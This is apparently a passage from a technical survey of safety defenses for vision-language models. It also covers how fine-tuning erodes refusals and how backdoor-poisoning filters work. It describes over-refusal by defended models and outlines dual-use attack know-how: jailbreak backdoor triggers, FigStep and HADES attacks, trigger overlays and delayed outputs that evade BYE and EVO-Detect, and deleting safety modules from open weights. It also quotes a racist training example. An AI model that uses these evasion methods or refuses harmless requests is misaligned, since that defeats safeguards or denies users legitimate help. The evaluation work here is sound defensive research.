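A robust encoder alone doesn't make a model more likely to refuse, so some teams change the language model's input in other ways. SafeVLM and its successors add modules that flag risky images, TGA trains the model to process images more like text, and BaThe inserts a learned prompt between the image and the request.

### SafeVLM's projector, tokens and head

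*Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeVLM, which adds three parts to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The safety projector is a second projector that takes the same CLIP output as the original one and learns to detect signs of risk. The safety tokens are learned vectors placed alongside the output of both projectors. The safety head is a classifier that combines these features with the user's request to assign one of six risk types, such as privacy or fairness, and one of three risk levels.

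Training has two stages. In the first, the original model stays frozen while the new parts train on about 14,000 examples, roughly 11,000 of them with risky images. In the second, the new parts are frozen and the language model trains on about 100,000 examples, most of them ordinary. CLIP and the original projector stay frozen in both stages. On A100 GPUs, the first stage took about one hour and the second about eight. Some of the data is hard for outsiders to obtain, including 5,000 political images that the team won't post publicly.

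When the model is in use, the head's labels determine how the system rewrites the request. For risk type t and level l, the language model receives

rule(t, l) + request,

where the rule is a short written instruction. An operator can change the rules without retraining anything. A service for adults might allow descriptions of lawful gambling, while one for children tells the model to decline. This makes SafeVLM partly an inference-phase defense, though the added parts need little computation compared with generating the answer.

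The next table shows what the head and tokens contribute. GPT-4 models scored the answers for safety, with 10 the best.

| Model | RTVLM | Political images | Pornography | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.39 | 7.00 | 1.19 | 5.67 |
| SafeVLM without head or tokens | 7.59 | 6.97 | 1.51 | 6.34 |
| With tokens only | 7.63 | 6.84 | 1.61 | 6.43 |
| With head only | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.64 | 7.15 |
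| With both | 8.26 | 8.91 | 6.82 | 7.20 |

The head matters far more than the tokens, which have almost no effect on their own. Part of the head's effect probably comes from the written rules it selects. A separate detector such as LlavaGuard could select the same rules for an unmodified LLaVA, and comparing the two setups would show whether the head needs to be inside the model.

SafeVLM gains 1.87 points on the RTVLM benchmark, but 1.2 of those points appear before the head or tokens are added. Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of RTVLM and tested on the other 20%. SafeVLM's lead over GPT-4V on this benchmark (8.26 against 7.92) is therefore weak evidence that it is the safer model.

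SafeVLM became more cautious with text too. The share of harmless XSTest questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 78.1%, while written requests with a suffix demanding compliance still succeeded 69.9% of the time, down from 78.3%. VLGuard fine-tuning blocked far more of these attacks and slightly increased the share of harmless questions the model answered. SafeVLM was designed for risky images, but its improvement against these text attacks was small given how many more harmless questions it refused.

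The head also flagged ordinary images as unsafe. It classified posters as deceptive advertising, photos of celebrities as privacy violations, and translation tasks as jailbreaks, so the model scored zero on translation in the MME benchmark. The team then loosened the filter, and SafeVLM's total MME score rose from 1,470 to 1,763, close to LLaVA's 1,774. Because they adjusted the filter after seeing the MME results, the final score doesn't show how often the head would wrongly flag new images.

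### A single token, and a better dataset

*PSA-VLM* (2024) keeps SafeVLM's three parts and two-stage training, so it develops the idea rather than testing it independently. *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the design. Its model, SafeLLaVA, adds one learned "safety meta token" to the image patches before they enter CLIP. The token gathers information from the patches inside the encoder, then passes with them into the language model. A small head also uses the token to classify the type of harm. Given a photo of a credit card and the question "How to use this?", the model refuses and labels the image "identity data exposure" with 99.2% confidence.

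Most of SafeLLaVA is trainable, including the encoder, the projector and small matrices added to the language model. The loss has one term for the answer and one for the category:

L = −log p(answer | image, request) − log p(category | safety token).

The training data covers five combinations of image and text. The image alone, the text alone, or both can be unsafe. If both look safe, the combination may be harmful or harmless. There are 15,114 examples on 6,782 images, with 10,951 examples for training and the rest for a benchmark. GPT-4o helped check the images and wrote the questions and answers.

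The first ablation partly separates the effect of the token from that of the data. A LLaVA model trained on VLGuard had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 55.2% on the HoliSafe benchmark. Adding the token lowered this to 48.0%, and then adding the HoliSafe data lowered it to 13.3%, so the data accounts for 35 of the 42 points. Nobody tested the new data without the token, so the token's contribution to the final model could be larger or smaller than seven points.

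SafeLLaVA also did well on outside tests. The 7B model gave safe answers to 81.4% of VLSBench requests and 68.3% of SIUO requests, compared with 21.3% and 43.1% for VLGuard. As with VLGuard, general caution may explain some of the VLSBench result. The 7B model refused 3.3% of HoliSafe's harmless questions, up from 2.5% for the original LLaVA, and the 13B model refused 6.1%, up from 1.6%.

These refusal rates may make the defenses look better than they are because the labels are debatable. In one HoliSafe example, a user asks for the features of an ID card in a picture, and an ordinary description counts as a successful attack. But a person who needs help reading an ID card would see a refusal as a failure.

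Models can also predict some of the benchmark's labels from the written request alone. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) had 14 models rank 1,400 HoliSafe cases by risk using only the request. In these cases, the image and text each look safe and only the combination determines the label. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.914, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one 91.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Seven models ranked the cases better from the request alone than from the scene. SafeLLaVA's ASR on the harmful cases of this kind was 4.3%, compared with 44.9% for VLGuard, but it could have learned some of this from the wording, since the training and test questions come from the same procedure.

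Lee and colleagues presented a later version of the work as a CVPR 2026 Findings poster. They call the added part a visual guard module and extend the approach to six models from the LLaVA, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL families. Average scores on general benchmarks stayed within about 1.2 points of those of the original models, although the 27B Gemma model's score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, fell from 52.6% to 47.7%.

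Its ablations vary the module's size and the mix of training data. Going from two layers to five lowered ASR only from 15.4% to 13.2%, and wider layers didn't help. The number of ordinary training examples mattered more. Increasing it from zero to 15,000 raised ASR from 10.4% to 19.2% and reduced refusals of harmless questions from 1.0% to 0.1%. The team chose 10,000, about as many as the safety examples. All of these runs include the module, so they provide no further evidence on whether it is needed.

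### Where refusals begin

TGA is based on the idea that refusals begin in particular layers of the language model, and that a harmful image doesn't reach those layers in a form that triggers a refusal. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a model to caption 20,531 images of subjects such as guns, alcohol and blood, then asked several LVLMs to describe either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic response to 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun images.

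To find where refusals start, they took the hidden state at each layer j and applied the model's output matrix to it, as if that layer were the last. This gives a probability P_j(x) for every possible next word x. The change from the previous layer is

D_j(x) = log [P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x)].

The method located the first layer where a word such as "sorry" had the largest increase. The model's attention to harmful words also peaked around this layer. Hiding those words from five layers at a time reduced refusals most when they were the five layers the method had identified. This is reasonable evidence that these layers matter for written requests.

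The evidence for images is weaker. At the identified layers, the hidden states of an image and its caption were less similar than the corresponding vectors in CLIP, but similarities from two different networks aren't on the same scale. Xu and colleagues also added the caption's average hidden state to the image's hidden states, which increased refusals, especially at the identified layers. However, the added state carries information from the caption's harmful words, so the layers may have responded to the caption rather than the image.

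The correction by Liu, Shang and colleagues provides better support because it restored LLaVA's refusals without adding any harmful text. Two inference-phase methods also suggest that models retain the ability to refuse. *VLM-Guard* (2025) steers image requests with a direction taken from the language model's processing of text, and *ETA* (2024) reduces unsafe answers by starting responses with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant".

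### TGA's loss and how much safety carries over

TGA acts on this diagnosis during LLaVA's ordinary training. For every training image, LLaVA-1.5-13B writes a caption, and a retrieval model finds a related text in a collection of about 1.16 million. Let I_j, C_j and R_j be the average hidden states at layer j for the image, its caption and the retrieved text. The added loss is the sum over all layers of

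−cos(I_j, C_j) + log(1 + exp[cos(R_j, C_j) − cos(I_j, C_j)]).

The first term pulls the image's hidden states toward those of its caption. The second penalizes the model if the image is less similar to the caption than the retrieved text is. The retrieved text sets the minimum because it is already text and covers a related subject. For example, if the image's similarity to the caption is 0.4 and the retrieved text's is 0.6, one layer contributes about 0.40 to the loss. Raising the image's similarity to 0.8 lowers this to about −0.20. The caption's states are fixed targets during each step.

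Training keeps the usual loss on the answer. The first stage trains only the projector, and the second trains everything. The data is LLaVA's own and has no refusals paired with images, but the retrieval collection includes 5,000 harmful texts generated by Vicuna-13B, so the training does involve some safety-related material.

The averages below weight seven categories of harmful images equally. ECSO is the inference-phase method that checks each answer, and textual unlearning is another text-only method.

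| Method | Harmful images with a response judged non-toxic |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 with Mistral-7B | 0.9% |
| Safety-tuned text model, ordinary LLaVA training | 7.8% |
| Textual unlearning | 13.5% |
| ECSO | 19.0% |
| TGA with Mistral-7B | 21.2% |
| Mistral-7B alone, given the captions as text | 33.8% |

TGA recovers almost two thirds of the safety that Mistral shows with captions, which supports the claim that text-only safety training can carry over to images. But it still fails on nearly four in five images, and ECSO does almost as well without retraining the model. The failures are partly due to Mistral's weak safety. Applying TGA to the safety-tuned text model in the second row would be a much better test of the method, but Xu and colleagues trained that model only in the ordinary way.

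Retrieved text may also account for some of the gain, because the full method can use it during inference as well as training. It can't explain the whole result, since giving retrieved text to ordinary LLaVA had little effect and TGA still beat LLaVA without it. Using retrieved text requires searching the text collection for each new image.

The share of safe responses to FigStep attacks was 17.4%, up from 0.6% for LLaVA-1.5, so most attacks still worked. On SIUO, the share rose from 21.6% to 30.8%. The paper also reports results for a role-play attack, but for four of the seven models they match the averages from the ordinary image test to two decimal places, so that column was probably copied by mistake and is best ignored.

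TGA kept LLaVA's general ability, but there is no direct test of over-refusal. The examples of success include refusals to describe a young man drinking beer, a hand holding a cigarette and a person holding a knife. Most users would call the first two over-refusals, so a higher safety score on this test may partly mean a less useful model.

### BaThe's learned prompt

*BaThe* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reverses the jailbreak backdoor, an attack that trains a model to answer harmful requests when they come with a secret word, such as "SUDO". In *BaThe*, the harmful request is the trigger and a refusal is the response. In place of the secret word, the system always inserts 20 learned vectors, called the wedge, between the image and the request.

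Training leaves every weight in the model unchanged and adjusts only the wedge w to minimize

−log p(answer | image, w, request).

The training set has 2,000 harmful requests with images from JailBreakV-28K and 8,000 ordinary questions from LLaVA's data. To get the refusals, the team added "Reject the previous instruction" to the harmful requests and collected the model's replies. Training takes one A100 GPU. The wedge contains just 81,920 numbers for a 7B LLaVA model with vectors of length 4,096.

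Ye and colleagues class BaThe as a training-phase defense, but it hardly counts as a structural change. It is best described as safety fine-tuning of a prompt, called the wedge, instead of the weights. The wedge enters the model exactly as a written prompt would, and the loss is the same as in safety fine-tuning with four ordinary examples for each refusal. The idea came from backdoor attacks, but ordinary prompt tuning would produce the same training procedure.

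The wedge worked well on three 7B LLaVA models. On LLaVA-1.5, the HADES attack succeeded 94% to 99% of the time without a defense, depending on the category of harm, 22% to 42% with ECSO, and less than 1% with the wedge. Chen and colleagues call HADES an unknown attack because its examples weren't in the training data. But the version they describe hides keywords in an image and adds a generated picture, and JailBreakV-28K includes attacks with both features. Attacks that differ more from the training data might still succeed.

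Ten vectors gave much weaker protection, while 20 or more brought ASR close to zero. Replacing the wedge with learned image noise barely helped. A wedge trained on LLaVA-1.5 also failed on LLaVA-1.6, where ASR stayed between 93% and 97%, so each model needs its own wedge.

Accuracy on MMBench fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points on two models and by 3.3 on the third. Chen and colleagues say that BaThe avoids over-refusal, but support this mainly with examples. MMBench's multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

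### Comparing the evidence

| | SafeVLM | SafeLLaVA | TGA | BaThe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B; later Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL | A LLaVA-style model with Mistral-7B | Three 7B LLaVA models |
| Main safety tests | RTVLM, risky images, written attacks | HoliSafe, VLSBench, MM-SafetyBench, SIUO | Descriptions of harmful images, FigStep, SIUO | MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, HADES |
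| Main ablation | Head and tokens | Token and training data | Retrieved text | Length of the wedge |
| Evidence on over-refusal | XSTest, text only | Harmless questions from its own benchmark | None | Examples |
| Addition in use | Classifier and rewritten request | One token and a small head | Text search for the full method | 20 vectors |

BaThe has the lowest attack success rates, but SafeLLaVA has the broadest evidence, including outside tests where the harm depends on the image. SafeLLaVA's results are probably due largely to its data. SafeVLM has the clearest evidence that an added module makes a difference, since its pornography score barely improved without its safety head.

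None of these evaluations includes a strong attack that alters pixels to defeat the finished system. SafeVLM's head depends on frozen CLIP, so an image that causes errors in CLIP may also cause errors in the head. SafeLLaVA trains its encoder, but not on altered images.

The gaps in over-refusal testing are just as important. SafeVLM's XSTest result covers text only, but Zhang and colleagues found that adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of borderline harmless questions by about 30 points. *SafeRI* (2026), a newer method that intervenes at individual tokens, includes both XSTest and MSSBench in its evaluation, and the older methods need the same tests.

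Independent replication also seems to be lacking. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) uses HoliSafe data to train and test a safety detector for a different type of model. This shows that others find the dataset useful, but it doesn't test SafeLLaVA's token.

### Removing the defense from open weights

Someone who holds the weights can remove BaThe completely by deleting the 20 vectors, because the original model is unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that the wedge is hard to steal because it doesn't correspond to any readable text. That may help against users who try to make a hosted model reveal its prompt, but it doesn't stop someone who controls the software.

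SafeVLM's head is also easy to bypass, since the model's owner can stop the system from rewriting requests. Some protection would remain in the language model's weights. The ablation suggests that this would preserve much of the RTVLM gain but almost none of the protection against pornography. If the second stage used small added matrices and the developer distributes them separately, the owner can delete them too.

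Deleting SafeLLaVA's head would remove the category label but not the refusals. Deleting its token might weaken the refusals, but the ablation suggests that most of the safety comes from training on the HoliSafe data. This training also changed the encoder and projector. TGA has no safety module to delete, and it would still be somewhat safer than LLaVA without the retrieved text.

These predictions rely on models trained with and without each part. A model trained with a token may behave differently when that token is removed, so developers should delete the part from the finished model and repeat the safety tests. Even if the defense still works after the part is deleted, someone can download the original LLaVA instead. Removable modules are therefore most useful on a hosted service, where the operator controls the weights and users can only send requests.

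## Whether the defenses survive later fine-tuning and poisoned data

Developers often fine-tune a model after someone else has added safety defenses. A hospital might train it on medical scans, or a company might upload its own data to a provider's fine-tuning service. This training can undo the model's refusals of harmful requests even if every new example is harmless.

### How harmless data erodes refusals

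Later fine-tuning normally minimizes only the loss on the new data and leaves out L_safe, the loss on refusals. With a small learning rate η, one training step changes L_safe by about

−η · (g_safe · g_new),

where g_safe and g_new are the gradients of the safety loss and the new loss. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and L_safe rises, so refusals become less likely.

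The effect also occurs in text-only and audio models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates for two text-only models after fine-tuning on math problems, sentiment labels or code. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless audio raised jailbreak success rates from single digits to as much as 87%. The tuned models still detected harm internally but had mostly stopped refusing.

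The most direct test on LVLMs comes from Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for safety on VLGuard and SPA-VL together, then fine-tuned it on six ordinary datasets in turn, including driving scenes, photo captions and science questions. In a second version, 0.1% of the new examples were harmful. The table shows ASR after the sixth dataset. Safe Delta is a protection method from text-only models, and HPA is the team's own method.

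| Training after the defense | Harmful requests about harmless images | Harmful images | Ch3EF benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 2.04% | 6.37% | 2.86% |
| Six ordinary tasks | 76.88% | 25.34% | 25.46% | 42.56% |
| Six tasks, Safe Delta | 1.25% | 4.56% | 9.24% | 5.02% |
| Six tasks, HPA | 0.72% | 4.30% | 9.24% | 4.75% |
| With 0.1% harmful data | 81.54% | 45.70% | 47.43% | 58.22% |
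| With 0.1% harmful data, Safe Delta | 50.90% | 5.66% | 16.22% | 24.26% |
| With 0.1% harmful data, HPA | 1.43% | 5.66% | 14.58% | 7.22% |

The values in the first column rose the most, probably because the six tasks pair ordinary pictures with questions that always get an answer. A harmful request about an ordinary picture looks more like that data than a request about a hateful meme does.

However, the starting model had completed only the first of LLaVA's two training stages before the safety training, and it scored 0.02% on TextVQA. A model that can barely answer ordinary questions has to change a lot to learn new tasks, so its refusals may weaken faster than those of a fully trained model.

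After each round of tuning, HPA restores the weight-matrix columns that matter most for safety to their old values. It estimates which columns these are from eight harmful requests and the defended model's own refusals. It restores between 5% and 15% of the columns, depending on the layer, and adjusts the rest of the update to interfere less with the old weights. Restoring the safety columns alone cut the average ASR from 58.22% to 6.02% in the experiment with harmful data, so the other steps mainly help with ordinary tasks. HPA protects a model only if the person tuning the model chooses to use it. Two of the three safety tests also come from VLGuard, which supplied part of the original safety training data.

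A simpler idea is to freeze the language model's layers that are most involved in refusals. Lee and colleagues tried this when they converted LLaMA-2 and found that it helped mainly with written requests. In Wang and colleagues' test, freezing gave an average ASR of 46.35%, slightly worse than no protection.

### Training on one harmful subject

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested fine-tuning on harmful data that covers only one subject. They used Gemma3-4B, an open Google model, and relied on its built-in safety training. Their dataset, Faces, pairs about 1,800 photographs of people with questions that invite racial stereotypes and answers that endorse them. Two large models wrote the questions and answers. One question asks whether a Black teenager is already involved in street crime, and the answer claims that gangs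 have recruited him.

They trained on 1,500 examples with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the original weights; the rank sets the size of these matrices. They then tested the model on subjects outside the training data, using 150 written prompts and 250 ordinary questions about COCO photographs. The model answered each one three times, and a judge model scored every answer for misalignment from 0 to 100. The results below are averages of the worst score for each prompt or question. They measure how bad the answers to ordinary questions became, so they aren't comparable with ASR.

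| Gemma3-4B | Questions with images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.37 | – |
| Faces, rank 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| Faces, rank 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |
| Faces, rank 128, then harmless tuning | 40.79 | – |
| Faces, rank 128, with steering | 50.36 | – |

At rank 8, a text-only test would have missed the damage completely. But the two tests use different questions, and many COCO photographs show people, as the training images did. Some of the gap may therefore come from the subject matter rather than the presence of an image. Asking the same questions with and without a picture would separate these two effects.

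Gulati and Raval also varied the share of harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, the score on questions with images was 39.12, more than half of the 70.71 reached with 100%. The paper gives the same score and margin of error for rank 8, so one of the two may be a copying error. The paper also has no run with 0% harmful data, which would show how much of the change comes simply from tuning on faces.

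They tried two repairs. The first was another round of tuning on about 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails-V, unrelated to the Faces data, which cut the score by 42%. The second was steering, an inference-phase method that replaces a hidden state h with

h − α · c,

where c is the average difference between the hidden states of the tuned and original models. The best result was 50.36, with α = 1.7 at layer 20. The same strength at layer 25 gave 69.09, probably because the answers became less coherent. Computing c requires the original model, and someone who still has it could often just start again from there.

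Research on text-only models gives reason for caution about the partial recovery. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that misalignment rates depend on the choice of questions and judge, and that these rates can conflate misalignment with lost ability.

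### How BYE filters poisoned examples

A content filter could probably catch many of the Faces examples, because their answers are openly racist. A backdoor example can be harder to catch if the picture and the answer each look harmless and only the trigger connects them.

BYE (Believe Your Eyes) looks for the trigger's effect on attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a small trigger patch pulls attention away from the rest of the picture.

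The provider first fine-tunes the model on the whole suspect dataset, including any poisoned examples. It then runs the tuned model on every training example and records how much attention the first token of the answer gives to each image token. For one layer, let a₁ to a_T be these weights, averaged over the layer's attention heads. Their entropy is

H = −Σ a_t · log a_t.

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens. If attention is spread evenly over all of them, H is log 576, or about 6.4. If it is spread evenly over only four, H is log 4, or about 1.4.

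Only some layers separate poisoned from clean examples, so BYE has to find them. For each layer, it fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the examples and computes

separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. It keeps the layers that score at least 2. BYE then averages each example's entropy over those layers, fits two curves again and deletes the examples in the lower group. Finally, the provider repeats the fine-tuning on what is left. The method needs no labels or clean reference data, but it does require a second training run.

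To test it, Rong and colleagues put a small black square in the center of 10% of the training images and changed their answers to "Backdoor Attack!". The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of test images with the square for which the model outputs this phrase.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ASR without BYE | With BYE | Poisoned examples found | InternVL2.5-8B, ASR without BYE | With BYE | Poisoned examples found |
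|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 97.32% | 0.05% | 94.69% | 97.12% | 8.97% | 97.91% |
| IconQA | 87.85% | 0.00% | 86.40% | 92.13% | 6.87% | 91.00% |
| Flickr30k | 82.80% | 1.40% | 80.30% | 76.60% | 12.40% | 82.00% |
| RSVQA | 99.90% | 0.00% | 99.40% | 99.76% | 7.18% | 99.80% |

Between 92% and 99.9% of the examples that BYE deleted were poisoned, and scores on clean test data fell by at most about two points. The share of poisoned examples found doesn't predict ASR well. On ScienceQA, BYE missed about 13 of the roughly 620 poisoned examples for InternVL, and the trigger still worked 9% of the time. It missed about 33 for LLaVA, yet the trigger almost never worked.

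### What an attacker could change

Rong and colleagues scattered several patches across each image. BYE still found 88.56% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate was only 1.16%, but about a fifth of the examples it deleted were clean.

An attacker who knows how BYE works would do better to spread the trigger over the whole image, for example as a faint overlay. The model must then use the whole image to detect the trigger, so entropy need not fall. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) tested this on ScienceQA. With InternVL2.5, BYE found none of the poisoned examples, and ASR was 91.42%, compared with 93.60% without a filter. With LLaVA-NeXT, BYE was worse than no filter. The overlay can raise entropy, so BYE removed clean examples and kept poisoned ones. The retrained model got every clean question wrong and responded to the trigger every time.

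BYE also had trouble with ordinary patches on newer models. Its F1 score was 97.87 on InternVL2.5 but 25.05 on Qwen3-VL and 6.71 on LLaVA-NeXT. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of deletions that were correct. On Qwen3-VL, BYE found nearly all the poisoned examples, but only by flagging more than two thirds of the dataset.

Liu and colleagues' replacement, TCAP, checks how attention divides among the system instructions, the image and the user's text. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EVO-Detect, which follows the first five tokens of the answer and measures how much the predictions change without the image or the text. It needs a small set of clean reference examples, 64 in the main tests. Huang and colleagues compared the three filters on triggers in the image, the text, or both.

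| Filter | Image triggers, ASR | Text triggers, ASR | Combined triggers, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| BYE | 69.7% | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| TCAP | 36.0% | 43.4% | 71.8% |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |

These figures may understate how well BYE works. For patches on ScienceQA with InternVL2.5, Huang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 83.5% after filtering, but Rong and colleagues report 8.97%, and the TCAP team also found that BYE caught nearly every poisoned example.

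An attacker can try to evade EVO-Detect by delaying the malicious text until after the fifth token, where the detection window ends. With a delay of seven tokens, a combined trigger worked 43.3% of the time. Extending the window to twelve tokens reduced this to 3.3%, but an attacker could respond with a longer delay.

Another approach keeps the poisoned examples but changes the training so that the model is less likely to learn the trigger. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) used this approach to reduce the attack success rate on Flickr30k from 98.2% to 53.0%, which is still far too high.

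None of these methods addresses the damage from fine-tuning on ordinary data, because that data contains no trigger to find. The BYE and TCAP tests also use a fixed phrase as the malicious answer, so they don't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Which defenses have been tested after more training

The best evidence on defenses that use curated examples is the rise from 2.86% to 42.56% in the study by Wang and colleagues. Their model had learned from VLGuard's refusals and SPA-VL's preference pairs together, so the result can't show which kind of training has the longer-lasting effect. There is no clear evidence on preference optimization alone. Training one copy of a model on each dataset and then fine-tuning both on the same six tasks would settle this.

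Most evidence on whether unlearning lasts comes from work with goals other than removing harmful answers. Lin and colleagues found that retraining on unrelated pictures didn't bring back faces a model had unlearned, and *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) deals with hallucinations. There is no known test of whether an LVLM that has unlearned harmful answers, such as the RMU model in *Safety Mirage*, stays safe after ordinary tuning. The face result is mildly encouraging, but it may not carry over, because unrelated data doesn't contain the forgotten names, whereas almost any tuning set rewards the model for answering.

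Robust encoders have an advantage here because the usual LLaVA-1.5 recipe, as *Double Visual Defense* (2025) notes, freezes the encoder during fine-tuning, so its weights can't change. The robustness results from Malik and colleagues come from models whose language model was instruction-tuned with the robust encoder in place. But not everyone freezes the encoder. Gulati and Raval, for example, applied LoRA to the vision layers too. There is no known test of a robust encoder after ordinary tuning of the encoder itself. Malik and colleagues found that updating it reduced robustness even when the training included altered images, and training on ordinary images would do even less to preserve robustness.

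There is also no known test of whether added modules survive later fine-tuning. BaThe's wedge didn't transfer between LLaVA versions, so a heavily tuned model may need a new one. SafeVLM's head could keep adding safety rules to requests, but the tuned language model might be less likely to follow them. Most of SafeLLaVA's safety seems to come from its training data, so its refusals may weaken much as VLGuard's do.

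## How far results from different studies can be compared

The published attack success rates for these defenses can't be put into one ranking, as the results for the FigStep attack show. Four studies ran FigStep on LLaVA-1.5 before and after training the model on VLGuard: one by Zong and colleagues, one by Wang, Guan and colleagues, and two benchmarks covering many attacks and defenses, *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025).

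| Study | Original LLaVA-1.5 | After VLGuard | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Guan and colleagues | 100% | 0% | the answer has no refusal phrase |
| Zong and colleagues | 90.4% | 0% | the answer has no refusal phrase |
| Weng and colleagues | 50.5% | 0% | a classifier finds that the answer carries out the request |
| Jia and colleagues | 15.5% | 0% | the answer is harmful, on topic and detailed |

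The model defended with VLGuard scores zero every time, so the benefit credited to VLGuard equals the undefended model's score, which ranges from 15 to 100 points. Differences in the scoring rule explain some of this range. The requests also differ. Weng's team made FigStep pictures from 200 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while Jia's team generated its own requests.

### What counts as a harmful answer

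Weng and colleagues scored the same answers with both the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4. On LLaVA-1.5, FigStep succeeded 50.5% of the time according to the classifier and 84% according to GPT-4. For ImgJP, which alters pixels, the two scores were close (42.1% and 46.1%, averaged over six models). The team's explanation is that models often describe the harmful words in a picture without acting on them, and GPT-4 counts the description as unsafe. GPT-4 was given only the answer, so it could not check whether the answer did what the attacker wanted. The attack with the highest average success rate was HADES according to GPT-4 but ImgJP according to the classifier.

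Text-only models have the same problem. In *MultiBreak* (2026), success rates for the same attacks on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B differed by about 30 points between two newly released judges.

Irrelevant answers also make results harder to compare. Faced with FigStep, InstructBLIP repeated the text in the picture, and MiniGPT-4 apologized that it couldn't generate images. Both responses count as safe, although neither model had understood the task well enough to refuse it. Jia's team counts an attack as successful only if the answer scores at least 3 for harmfulness (out of 10), for how well it fits the request (out of 5) and for detail (out of 5). A harmful answer that is too vague to use therefore counts as a failed attack. This is a sensible measure of danger, but it makes a model that gives answers with little detail look well defended.

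Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, report a second rate that leaves misread requests out:

conditional ASR = successful attacks / (all requests − misread requests).

If a model answers 10 of 100 requests harmfully and misreads 60, its ordinary rate is 10% and its conditional rate, which excludes the misread requests, is 25%. The same exclusion would raise the rate for the unlearning method RMU on VLGuard's questions from 1.29% to about 21%, because nearly all of its answers were irrelevant. Both rates are correct, but readers can't see that a choice was made if a paper reports only one.

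### The same dataset on different models

VLGuard's side effects vary between studies as much as its benefits do. Weng and colleagues found that training LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard barely changed its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 30.6 to 30.7. In their SafeGRPO paper (CVPR 2026), Rong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard as a baseline. Its MM-Vet score fell from 62.9 to 30.9, its average over five ability tests fell from 78 to 17, and its refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests rose from 21% to 95%.

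The drop in ability that Rong's team reports does not establish that VLGuard severely harms newer models. Rong's team attributes the drop partly to the tuned model no longer answering in the format the tests expect. Weng's team mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples, as VLGuard's developers recommend, but Rong's team does not mention doing so. Rong's team was also tuning a competitor's method, so it had little reason to spend much time optimizing it.

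The choice of benchmark can matter just as much. LLaVA trained on VLGuard scored nearly perfectly on VLSafe but poorly on VLSBench, and FARE looked far less robust when Malik and colleagues tested it with stronger attacks. Comparing datasets on one base model, as the ContraSafe-VL team did, removes only the differences due to the base model.

### Two shared tests, one training-phase defense

MMJ-Bench was the first serious attempt to hold all test conditions fixed. It appeared at AAAI 2025, according to the reference list of *Dressed in Authority* (2026). It runs six attacks on six models and tests VLGuard and three inference-phase defenses. Of those three, AdaShield adds a warning to the prompt, CIDER checks for altered images, and JailGuard flags requests whose answers change when the image is rotated.

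The table gives success rates before and after VLGuard training, measured with the HarmBench classifier. The first row covers a plain harmful request with a blank image and no defense.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen-VL | MiniGPT-4-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 59.0% | 31.5% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| FigStep | 50.5% → 0% | 26.5% → 0% | 42.0% → 33.0% | 6.0% → 1.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 27.0% → 0% | 34.5% → 0% | 27.0% → 25.0% | 12.5% → 5.0% |
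| HADES | 42.5% → 0% | 32.5% → 0% | 11.0% → 8.5% | 22.0% → 3.0% |
| VisualAdv, 16/255 | 58.5% → 0% | 33.5% → 0% | 13.0% → 8.5% | 27.5% → 2.0% |
| ImgJP | 57.0% → 0% | 30.5% → 0% | 11.0% → 6.0% | 51.0% → 3.0% |
| AttackVLM | 62.5% → 0% | 25.0% → 0% | 7.5% → 2.5% | 44.0% → 0.5% |

VLGuard blocked every attack on the two LLaVA models but did little to protect Qwen-VL against pictures containing text. It had little effect on general ability, changing MM-Vet scores by less than three points in either direction. CIDER lowered every model's score, and AdaShield's stronger version halved LLaVA-1.5's.

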